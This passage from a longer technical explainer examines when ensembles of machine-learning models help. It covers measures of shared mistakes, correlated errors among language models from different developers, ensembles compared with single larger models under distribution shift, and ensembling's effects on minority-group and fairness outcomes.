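These differences made the ensembles more accurate. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% alone, and ALIGN, a model that learned from captioned web images, scored 75.5%. Together they reached 83.4%. Models trained on different datasets were also better at different subjects. CLIP, another caption-trained model, was better on man-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better on nature. Each tended to be more confident on the images that only it got right, so averaging their predictions often gave the correct answer. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds showed no such pattern.

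It is hard to say which change mattered most, because the models with the most distinct errors tended to differ in both objective and dataset. The new datasets were also much larger, so part of the gain may come from extra information. The gain varied a lot between pairs. Adding ALIGN raised one model from 80.9% to 84.9%, but raised another, which had also trained on a very large dataset, only from 82.9% to 83.2%.

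### How to measure shared mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes, because accurate models agree often just by being right. If two models have accuracy a and their errors are independent, both are right on a share a² of the questions and both are wrong on (1 − a)²:

| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Both wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% |
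| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 98.02% |

A measure called error consistency corrects for this. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give it as

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent errors, as in the last column of the table. A κ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than expected by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always coincide. Suppose two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of questions. Then κ is 0.44 if each model is 90% accurate and 0.79 if each is 60% accurate. For equally accurate models, κ equals the ordinary correlation between their errors.

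Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as a match. This is a drawback when disagreement is used as a warning, because only different answers would trigger it. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a version that counts only identical answers as agreement and uses the models' probabilities. A simpler alternative is to take the questions both models get wrong and measure how often they choose the same wrong answer. With four options, choosing at random among the three wrong ones would give a rate of 1/3. A high rate doesn't mean that joint errors are common, since two models might both be wrong on only 1% of questions but choose the same wrong answer every time.

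### Language models from different developers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the average was 60%. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs, and the models' deviations from human ratings were again strongly correlated.

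Using models from different developers helped only a little. In a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to the predicted rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added 13.5. On HuggingFace, sharing a company added 6.6 points, sharing a base architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.0. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

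The effect of family is similarly small in more recent models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mixture of benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.53 within a developer's family and 0.46 between families. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, contrary to the hypothesis that a judge from another family would share fewer errors.

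Errors from different models are still less correlated than errors in repeated answers from one model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates and found an error correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. But even at 0.59, averaging 30 answers reduces variance only as much as averaging 1.65 independent ones. These comparisons don't include models that differ only in their random seed, so they can't show how much more independence comes from changing the developer than from retraining the same model.

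Voting can work poorly when models make the same mistakes. On the questions about Colombian law in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. The weaker models also lowered the vote's score, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap.

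*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if models make independent errors, the best ensemble of a given size contains the most accurate models. A group of less accurate but more varied models can do better when errors are correlated.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole ensemble fails. For example, three models might each be wrong on half the questions, with no correlation between any two models' errors. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on 12.5% of questions. But the accuracies and pairwise correlations are the same if each question is missed by either exactly one model or all three, with the four possible patterns equally likely. In that case, all three are wrong on 25% of questions.

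Chen found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2%, compared with the 2.1% predicted by a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations between models. The exact ratio of observed to predicted failures is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number. The answers were also open-ended, so the models may have given different wrong answers to the problems they all failed.

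### Three forecasters and one outcome

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster.

The questions had already been resolved, so some answers may have been in the models' training data. When Spiro excluded 154 questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident, the mean correlation barely changed, at 0.78. Leaked answers therefore don't seem to explain the result, although this filter would miss an answer that was in the training data of only one or two models.

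A bigger problem is the definition of error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. The outcome enters every model's error, so the errors correlate even when the forecasts don't. Suppose half the questions resolve "yes", and two forecasters choose probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25, unrelated to the outcome or to each other. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 and that of each set of forecasts is 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

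0.25/(0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80

Forecasters with some skill would have a lower baseline, because their errors depend less on the outcome, but it would still be above zero. Spiro doesn't subtract such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 0.77 reflects similar forecasts. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. Averaging the models would not remove that bias.

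Whatever its cause, a correlation this high limits the benefit of averaging. Averaging three equally good forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces error variance by only 15% compared with using one. The three are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, slightly fewer than the 1.3 that Spiro reports.

### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree too much depends on how much independent models would agree, a baseline that researchers have to choose. Many studies adjust only for accuracy and not for differences in difficulty between questions.

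Suppose every model gets half the questions on a test right. On the other half, each model is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Each model is 80% accurate overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that two models will both be wrong on 4% of questions. They are both wrong on 8%, and κ is 0.25, although neither model's answer to a given question depends on the other's.

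To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i a difficulty term dᵢ and a weight aᵢ, which sets how strongly ability matters on that question. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted this formula to leaderboard data and looked for correlation between the errors it left unexplained. On Helm, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

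The result also depended on the set of models. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, those models appeared almost independent, but correlations among them emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. This happened because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers, so it treats a question that all the models get wrong as hard rather than as evidence of correlated errors.

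In the bird task, this could hide a shortcut. A difficulty model fitted to five networks that all rely on the background would rate the mismatched images as very hard and show no excess correlation. Adding networks that recognise the bird would show that the images aren't hard for every network.

Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any correlation, so the choice of baseline needs a justification from outside the data. They leave the Helm result undecided because its models may be too alike for anyone to tell shared flaws from difficult questions. On HuggingFace, they conclude that some shared behaviour remains, because the models cluster more by developer and family than by skill.

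For someone building an ensemble, the objection changes the explanation for shared errors more than the risk of them. In the example with easy and hard questions, two models both fail on 8% of the test whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy. Adding a model trained on different data may help if the errors come from a flaw the models share from their training data, though that model will probably also fail on questions that lack necessary information.

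The claim that better models are converging on the same errors is more open to doubt. Accurate models make most of their remaining errors on the hardest questions, which may have one especially plausible wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. Their wrong answers could then match more often even if the models had not become more alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for some wrong answers being closer to correct than others.

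Comparing pairs of models on the same questions avoids part of this problem. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated the agreement expected by chance partly from how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answers on each question. The average pair still agreed more often than this estimate, though questions that are hard for both models may account for much of the excess.

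They also compared the models' responses to unrelated open-ended prompts, using a compression program to detect shared patterns in the text. The corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 for pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. Agreement still fell as the writing became less similar after adjusting for the models' capability. Question difficulty doesn't readily explain this difference, because all the pairs answered the same questions. The relationship was modest, but it suggests that some models fail more independently than others and that their outputs can help identify which ones.

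Similar models also don't necessarily all fail together. *Monoculture or Multiplicity* (Gorecki and Hardt, 2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar, but rarely all rejected the same person.

### When can joint errors be avoided?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study how to train k accurate classifiers that are rarely all wrong on the same input. They distinguish errors caused by the training sample from errors caused by the random seed. Retraining on the same sample can reduce only the errors caused by the seed.

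Their example of the first kind is a rare group that the sample happens to miss. If the group is a share p of the population, a sample of n people misses it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a group of one in a thousand, this is 37% with 1,000 training examples and 0.7% with 5,000. When the group is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes its members from everyone else. Predicting the rare label widely doesn't help, because the model would then be wrong about too many other people. Cohen and colleagues prove that in such cases, reducing the probability of joint failure to γ can require a sample larger by a factor proportional to log(1/γ).

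Their positive result requires a stable training method. With a fixed seed, the method must give the same answer on a given input for two random training samples with probability at least 1 − ρ. Let q be the probability that a single training run gets this input wrong, and assume that q is below 1/2. The argument is:

1. Each seed has a usual answer, the one it gives on most training samples. A seed whose usual answer is wrong errs on at least half the samples, so at most a share 2q of the seeds can be like this.
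2. Because the answers rarely depend on the sample, on at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples no more than √ρ of the seeds depart from their usual answers.
3. On any of those samples, a new seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k new seeds are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ.

With q = 5%, ρ = 1% and five models, the bound is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, and it holds for at least 90% of training samples. Stability across samples helps because errors then come mainly from the seed, which is new for each model.

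Ordinary neural network training doesn't come with this guarantee, and methods that provide it can need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues note that training each model on a separate sample usually needs less data. If each model is then wrong with probability q, all k models are wrong with probability qᵏ. But dividing a fixed dataset gives each model fewer examples, which can raise q. Cohen and colleagues leave models that share pretrained components to future work.

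The theory also assumes that the training examples come from the same source as the inputs the models will be used on. In the version of the bird task with no mismatched training images, every separate sample would also lack those images. If nearly every training run learns the background rule, q is close to 1 on a mismatched image, and neither new seeds nor more data from the same source would make joint failure unlikely.

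## Is an ensemble more robust to shifted data than one larger model?

Ensembles handle shifted data better than their own members do, but it is much less clear whether they handle it better than a single network that uses the same amount of compute. Five networks take about five times as much compute to train and run as one. An engineer could use that compute for a single larger network, which would usually also outperform any one of the five.

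### The benchmark that made ensembles a standard choice

Much of the reputation of ensembles for handling distribution shift well comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They compared ensembles of ten networks with single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and several Bayesian methods, which learn a distribution over weights. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to make its confidence match its accuracy on held-out data.

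The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, each at five levels of intensity. The researchers measured accuracy and expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. If a network is 90% confident on a group of images but right on 70% of them, the gap for that group is 20 percentage points.

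Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the corruption grew stronger, but ensembles were the most accurate on corrupted images. Their calibration was about as good as other methods' under mild corruption and better under strong corruption. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images, but its calibration error rose significantly with the corruption, because a constant fitted to clean images may not suit corrupted ones. Ensembles of five models gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to fifty did slightly better.

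Ensembles did not perform best in every test. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, a Bayesian method had the best Brier score. In a test of predicting ad clicks, dropout scored better than ensembles on the same measure once the researchers randomised more than 60% of the categorical data.

To check whether ensembles did better only because they were bigger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the single network and the dropout network. This didn't improve accuracy or calibration under medium or strong corruption. But doubling the filters in every layer only roughly quadruples the number of weights, while an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. The test also wasn't designed to match the ensemble's accuracy on clean images, so it doesn't show how a single network with the same clean accuracy would perform on corrupted images.

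### Effective robustness

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* takes up that question. Abe and colleagues start from an earlier finding that a network's accuracy on its original test set often predicts its accuracy on a shifted one. Plotting the two accuracies for many single networks gives a trend line. A model has effective robustness if it does better on the shifted data than the line predicts:

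effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted from the original test set

Suppose single networks that score 90% on the original test set typically score 70% on the shifted one, and those that score 94% typically score 78%. If ensembling raises a network's scores from 90% and 70% to 94% and 78%, the ensemble gains eight points on the shifted data but has zero effective robustness, because a single network that scored 94% on the original set would also be expected to score 78% on the shifted one.

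Abe and colleagues estimated the trend from 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, then added ensembles of four networks that differed only in their random seed. For shifted data, they used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet, and ImageNetV2, a second test set collected by ImageNet's original procedure. They also tested on corrupted images. The ensembles fell on the same trend as the single networks. When they fitted separate lines to the two groups, the coefficients differed by at most 1%.

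The result was the same for log loss, the Brier score and a measure of calibration based on squared errors. Ensembles of four networks with similar accuracy but often different architectures also showed no effective robustness.

In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single larger network, WideResNet-18-4, both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the mildly shifted CIFAR-10.1. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 on much the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. The researchers would expect about the same correlation between two ensembles of equal performance.

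These results are compatible with the 2019 benchmark. An ensemble can beat its members on corrupted images because it is a better classifier in general, and Abe and colleagues confirm that ensembles do beat their members. They call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network on both kinds of data, and note that it isn't always easy to train a single network to match an ensemble. They dispute only that ensembles offer a kind of robustness that a better single network would lack.

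Comparing trend lines shows how ensembles and larger networks do on average, but it can hide the variation between seeds that underspecification produces. The fifty ImageNet networks of D'Amour and colleagues, for example, differed far more on pixelated photographs than on clean ones, so someone who trains one network might get one of the worst. An ensemble reduces this risk because its Brier score is never worse than its members' average on any data, shifted or not. A single larger network's performance still depends on the seed it was trained with.

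### Equal budgets for language models

Abe and colleagues matched models by performance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead matched them by cost, using language models. An ensemble of S members, each with N parameters, beats a single larger model if averaging the members lowers the loss more than the extra size does. Two scaling laws predict when this happens. If the larger model has S times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the two reductions in loss are

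from ensembling: (1 − 1/S) c N^(−γ)

from the larger model: (1 − S^(−α)) a N^(−α)

Here a and c are constants fitted to the models. Because the disagreement between seeds shrinks more slowly with size than the avoidable loss does, γ is smaller than α. The gain from ensembling therefore declines more slowly and eventually becomes the larger of the two, at

N* = [a(1 − S^(−α)) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ))

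A second comparison fixes only the training compute and lets the larger model also use more data. Its parameters and training text each grow by a factor of √S. This model is harder for the ensemble to beat, and the crossover comes at a larger size.

Ensembling three DataDecide C4 models, each with 1.28 billion parameters, lowered the loss by 0.014 nats per byte. The same training compute would be enough for one model with √3 ≈ 1.73 times as many parameters, trained on 1.73 times as much text. Using the best estimate of the irreducible loss, a single 1.28-billion-parameter model has an avoidable loss of 0.193 nats per byte. Avoidable loss falls as N^(−0.253) in this family, where N is the number of parameters, so the larger model would have about 13% less of it. This would lower the loss by 0.025 nats per byte, more than the ensemble did.

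The ratio of the ensemble's gain to the larger model's would have to rise by about 80% for the two gains to be equal. With the fitted exponents, making all the models ten times larger raises this ratio by only 23%, so the models would have to be several hundred times larger. The exact figure is unreliable because small changes in the exponents change it greatly.

In comparisons on ordinary web text, most ensembles had a higher loss than the larger model, though the gap generally narrowed as models grew. In theory, ensembles will eventually have the lower loss if both scaling laws continue to hold, but nobody has tested whether they hold at the sizes required.

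Ensembles did better on specialised data, including written music, chess games, chemical formulas and formal mathematical proofs. Some of the models had seen little like this in training. They sometimes disagreed several times more than on web text, and ensembles from several model families overtook larger models that used the same amount of compute. This is the best evidence that an ensemble can have an advantage on shifted data that it lacks on familiar data. However, the evidence is about log loss, and unfamiliar notation is a different problem from a misleading shortcut. If the members shared a shortcut, they would disagree little, and the ensemble would gain little over a larger model.

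### When the training data run out

A larger model has less of an advantage when there is no new text to train it on. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models on only 200 million tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of a word), repeated as often as was useful. With standard settings, too many repetitions or parameters made the models worse, because they overfitted the text. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, prevented this. The loss then fell steadily as models grew, towards an estimated limit of 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size.

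Ensembles of 300-million-parameter models did better, with an estimated limit of 3.34. Three members were enough to beat the limit for single models. Settings that were slightly worse for one model could be better for a large ensemble. With more repetitions and less weight decay, each member overfitted more, but the ensemble's limit fell to 3.27. The researchers suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different features of the data.

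The members have to be large enough, though. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models had a worse limit than single models of unlimited size. Increasing both the number and the size of the members worked best, with an estimated limit of 3.17. These limits are extrapolations from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. For single models, the estimate varied by up to 0.02 between seeds, much less than the gap between 3.43 and 3.34.

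These results show that an ensemble can be a better use of compute when data are scarce. This often applies to specialised tasks, where labelled examples are expensive and a larger network may have little more to learn from the few available. The results don't show that ensembles are more robust to shift, because the loss was measured on held-out text from the same source as the training data.

### Combining a standard and a robust model

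The ensembles so far mostly combine models trained for the same goal. Another option is to pair an ordinary model with one trained to be robust, for example by removing features that are known to be misleading. The robust model usually does better on shifted data but worse on the original kind. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, combine the two as follows:

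1. Apply temperature scaling to each model separately, so that its average confidence matches its accuracy on held-out data from the original source.
2. Average the two models' predicted probabilities.

The method needs no shifted data. Without the first step, an overconfident model would dominate the average even when it was wrong.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on eleven natural shifts. In one, for example, a model trained to classify land from satellite data outside Africa had to classify land in Africa. The average accuracies were:

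| Model | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The ensemble also beat pairs of standard models and pairs of robust models, which take about as much compute to run. It scored 1.6 points higher than the standard model on the original data and 9.3 points higher on the shifted data. Most of the gain on shifted data came from the robust member, which by itself scored 7.1 points higher than the standard model there, despite scoring lower on the original data.

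Whether the ensemble beats the robust model depends on how the shift affects the features that only the standard model uses. In the bird task, suppose a robust model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7. If the scenery is uninformative, a standard model that relies on it might give that class 0.5, and the average of 0.6 still yields the right prediction. If the scenery is typical of the wrong bird, the standard model might give the correct class only 0.1, and the average of 0.4 yields the wrong prediction.

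Kumar and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the ensemble is at least as accurate as both the standard and robust models when the misleading features disappear or become weaker, but that its accuracy falls between theirs when the features' correlation with the label reverses. Three datasets with reversed correlations, including Waterbirds, fit this prediction. The reported averages imply that the ensemble scored about 75% on its worst groups across these datasets, compared with 83% for the robust model and 61% for the standard one. Using the robust model alone would be better when such a reversal is likely.

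Adjusting the members' weights to maximise accuracy on the original data gave 72.1% on shifted data across all fourteen datasets, compared with 74.7% for the calibrated average. The original data can't show how much weight a model should get once the source changes.

### Choosing weights for an unknown shift

Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, choose weights that should keep working if the mix of classes changes. They first set a target τ for the Brier score on reference data. For any set of weights w, they then define fragility as the smallest κ for which

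error(w, q) ≤ τ + κ · KL(q, q_ref)

holds for every possible mix of classes q. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new mix from the reference mix, so fragility limits how fast the error can grow as the mix changes. The algorithm repeatedly finds the most damaging mix for the current weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on it.

The researchers combined eight language models and tested them on rating the sentiment of film reviews and sorting questions by type. In the most severe test, every example belonged to the class that the models found hardest. Accuracy on the film reviews was 25.1% with equal weights, 32.5% with the best competing method for choosing weights, and 36.3% with the new method. On the questions, the figures were 61.7%, 69.9% and 72.0%. A looser target τ improved accuracy under the severe shift but reduced it when the mix of classes stayed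 the same.

The advantage over the best single member was much smaller. On the questions, the ensemble averaged 74.1% across all levels of shift and the best model 71.3%. On the film reviews and on two datasets with natural shifts, the ensemble gained 0.4 to 0.6 points but required running eight models instead of one. Cetinkaya and colleagues didn't test a single larger model that uses as much compute as all eight. Their guarantee also covers only changes in how common each class is. If the inputs change and all eight models make the same mistake, no choice of weights can correct it.

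### Which comparison to use

The comparison with a single member is the relevant one for someone who already has a working network and can train more copies. Combining the copies with the original will probably improve accuracy on shifted data, and it reduces the risk of relying on an unlucky seed. The comparison is also relevant when the network can't easily be made larger, for example because a bigger one wouldn't fit on the available hardware.

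Someone planning a system from scratch should compare the ensemble with a larger model that uses the same amount of compute. The larger model is the safer default when there is plenty of fresh training data, while an ensemble becomes more attractive when data are limited. If others have already trained the models, training compute no longer matters, and an ensemble is worth using if it beats its best member by enough to justify running all of them.

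An engineer can't tell from either comparison whether an ensemble will perform well under a particular shift. That requires labelled examples from the new source, or at least some knowledge of which features are likely to change.

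## Does ensembling protect minority groups from spurious correlations?

An ensemble can improve average accuracy on shifted data and still fail badly on one group, such as waterbirds on land. Whether ensembling helps a group depends on how often the members classify its images correctly and whether they fail on the same ones.

### When does voting help a group?

Suppose each of five members is right on a share a of a group's images, independently of the others. With two classes, the majority is right with probability 10a³(1 − a)² + 5a⁴(1 − a) + a⁵:

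| Accuracy of each member | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 70% | 83.7% |
| 90% | 99.1% |

Majority voting helps on an image only if most ensemble members tend to classify it correctly. If each member classifies 30% of a group's images correctly and the members' errors are independent, voting nearly halves accuracy on that group.

But a group's average accuracy can hide differences between its images. Suppose the 30% average arises because each member has a 60% chance of classifying any image in one half of the group correctly, and all members get the same other half wrong. Voting raises accuracy on the easier half to 68% and leaves the other half at zero, so the group's accuracy rises from 30% to 34%.

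Voting also works at lower accuracies when there are many classes, because wrong votes can be split among several classes. If each member picks the correct class with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong classes with probability 0.1, the most popular answer among five members is right about 43% of the time, with ties broken at random.

Networks can do badly on a group because it is rare or hard to classify. Different seeds may then produce different mistakes that partly cancel in an ensemble. Networks can also do badly because they all learned a shortcut that gives the wrong answer for the group. Many real groups have both problems. Waterbirds on land, for example, are rare in the training set and always appear against a misleading background.

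### Classes that are hard to recognise

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023) argue in *FAIR-Ensemble* that ensembling makes classifiers fairer without any special effort. They trained ensembles of twenty networks that differed only in the random parts of training, and compared the ten classes a single network did best on with the ten it did worst on.

On CIFAR-100, ensembling ResNet-18 networks raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 49.7% to 59.1%, and on the best ten from 92.0% to 94.2%. Across six network designs, the worst classes gained 7 to 13 percentage points and the best gained 1 to 3.5. Average accuracy levelled off after four or five members, but accuracy on the worst classes kept rising in larger ensembles.

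Ko and colleagues explain this by disagreement between the networks. Two ResNet-18 networks disagreed on 39.9% of the test images from the worst classes and only 7.8% of those from the best. Many of the mistakes on the worst classes therefore differed between networks, so averaging could correct more mistakes there.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, however. Ko and colleagues ranked the classes by a single network's accuracy and then measured the gain over that network on the test set. They don't mention using separate images to rank the classes. If they used the same images for both, the worst ten would include some classes on which this network was merely unlucky, and almost any other network would do better on those. This regression to the mean would also make the gain on the best ten classes look too small.

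Comparing the ensemble with the average of all twenty members on the same classes would remove most of this bias. Overall average accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the classes were chosen, still rose substantially, from 73.6% to 78.2%.

Ko and colleagues also tested corrupted images. The largest relative gain was 20% under the mildest corruption and 40% under the most severe. Part of this increase may come from the lower starting accuracy, since a five-point gain is a 10% improvement on 50% accuracy but a 25% improvement on 20% accuracy.

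The paper's results were weaker on census data, where ensembles of decision trees predicted whether a person earns over $50,000. The text lists Black and American Indian people among those who benefited, but the table shows no change in accuracy for high earners in either group.

### Men and women without a shortcut

Low accuracy on a demographic group is a different problem from low accuracy on a class such as "otter". In *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*, Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) tested ensembles on groups of men and women, starting with simulated data in which they could control each group's size and difficulty.

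In one simulation, men made up 20% of the training data, and the researchers made the task harder for women by flipping 40% of their training labels. A single network had an average accuracy of 75.3%, with a gap of 1.9 points between the groups. An ensemble of twenty networks reached 78.3% and almost closed the gap. Ensembling improved accuracy for both groups and narrowed the gap at every combination of group size and label noise they tried.

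Claucich and colleagues then used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train networks to recognise blond hair. Few of the men in CelebA are blond, so a network can use gender as a shortcut. The researchers removed this correlation by selecting equal numbers of blond and non-blond men and women. The networks were still less accurate on men, so they tried training sets with more men. With 80% men, an ensemble of twenty networks improved accuracy by 1.5 points for men and 0.7 for women. Raising the share of men from 50% to 80% had a larger effect, reducing the accuracy gap between men and women by 3.4 points.

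On chest X-rays, a single network trained on a set that was 60% women was less accurate for women than for men. Ensembling improved accuracy more for women, and the larger ensembles were more accurate for women than for men. The gap was smallest with three members and then widened in women's favour.

These results support using ensembles for groups that are rare or hard to classify. They don't show whether ensembles help against the gender shortcut, because the researchers had removed it from the data.

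### Uneven gains

Ensembling doesn't always help the worse-off group most. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of ten networks on face photographs and chest X-rays, and examined fifteen combinations of dataset, task and protected group. Ensembling improved performance in all fifteen, but widened some gaps between groups.

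One of the clearest cases was a network that judged whether a person was under 40. Ensembling raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%, but it also widened the gap between men and women in true positive rate, the share of people in the positive class whom the model identifies correctly. The rate was 15.3 percentage points higher for men with single networks and 17.1 points higher with the ensemble, because it rose for men and stayed the same for women.

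False positives became less common for both groups, especially women, so the ensemble was more accurate for both even though this gap widened. This makes the result easier to reconcile with the gains Ko and colleagues report, since they measured only accuracy. Some gaps also narrowed. In gender classification, the difference in true positive rates between age groups fell from 11.4 to 10.7 points. In most cases, the changes from ensembling were much smaller than the gaps that single networks already had.

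Schweighofer and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to differences in diversity, which they measure by how much averaging the members' probabilities reduces the log loss. By this definition, a group with more diversity necessarily gains more in log loss. The link from diversity to accuracy and to the gaps between groups needs separate evidence.

In controlled experiments, models had to tell T-shirts from shirts using two pictures per input. One group's inputs showed the same picture twice, while the other's showed two different pictures of the same type of garment. Ensembling raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but nearly all the benefit went to the group with two different pictures. The gap in true positive rates between the groups grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

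A second version of the experiment started with random noise in place of the second picture for both groups, then gradually revealed a real picture for one of them. Ensembling barely changed the gap when both groups had only noise, but widened it by 5.5 points when one group had the full picture. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's several-features account, in which a group whose images contain only one useful feature has less to gain from ensembling.

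As a remedy, Schweighofer and colleagues recommend Hardt post-processing, which works on an already trained ensemble:

1. Choose a measure of the gap between groups and a limit for it.
2. Use labelled validation data to find a separate decision threshold for each group that keeps the gap within the limit with as little loss of accuracy as possible.
3. Apply those thresholds to new predictions instead of the usual 0.5.

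On the gender task, with a limit of 5 points, this method reduced the ensemble's gap in true positive rates from 10.7 to 5.4 points and left its accuracy at 91.3%. The method suits ensembles because they are better calibrated than single networks, so their accuracy peaks at a clear threshold for each group. Single networks had similar accuracy at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, and the best threshold varied from run to run.

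The method requires knowing each person's group when making a prediction, and it worked less well after a distribution shift. When the researchers applied thresholds chosen on one face dataset to another, the gap between groups in how often the model predicted the positive class fell from 18.1 to 11.7 percentage points, still far above the limit of 5.

### Groups that a shortcut misleads

Ko and colleagues tested ensembles on CelebA with the link between gender and hair colour intact. In the standard training set, only 1,387 of 162,770 photographs show blond men. An ensemble of twenty ResNet-18 networks raised overall accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04%, and accuracy on what the paper calls the protected gender attribute from 9.44% to 21.80%.

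The second pair of figures must refer to blond men, not to all men. Men appear in about 42% of the training photographs. If the test set is similar, a network that classified only 9.44% of men correctly could classify at most about 62% of all photographs correctly.

It also matters whether 9.44% is the average accuracy of the twenty members or the accuracy of one network. With two classes and majority voting, the ensemble classifies an image correctly only if at least ten of the twenty members do, even counting ties as correct. If the members' average accuracy is 9.44%, this can happen for at most 18.9% of the images, which is less than the reported 21.80%.

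Averaging probabilities could exceed that limit. If nineteen members give the correct class a probability of 0.48 and one gives it 0.99, the average is just over 0.5 and the ensemble is right, although only one member is. But the paper's graphs compare the ensemble with a single "base model", so the 9.44% more likely comes from one network with unusually low accuracy on blond men. Part of the gain would then come from replacing that network with more typical ones. The ensemble still misclassified 78% of blond men.

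*Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024) provides a better-documented baseline. The paper is mainly about training one network to copy an ensemble, but it also reports worst-group accuracy for ordinary voting ensembles. On CelebA, single ResNet-18 networks averaged 32.3% over three seeds, and the ensemble reached 37.2%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 54.1% to 59.3% with the ensemble.

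The CelebA result suggests that the networks made many of the same mistakes. If their errors had been independent, voting among five networks that were each 32.3% accurate would have lowered accuracy to about 19%, and a larger ensemble would have done worse. Accuracy rose slightly instead, so there must have been some blond men whom most networks classified correctly and many whom most got wrong.

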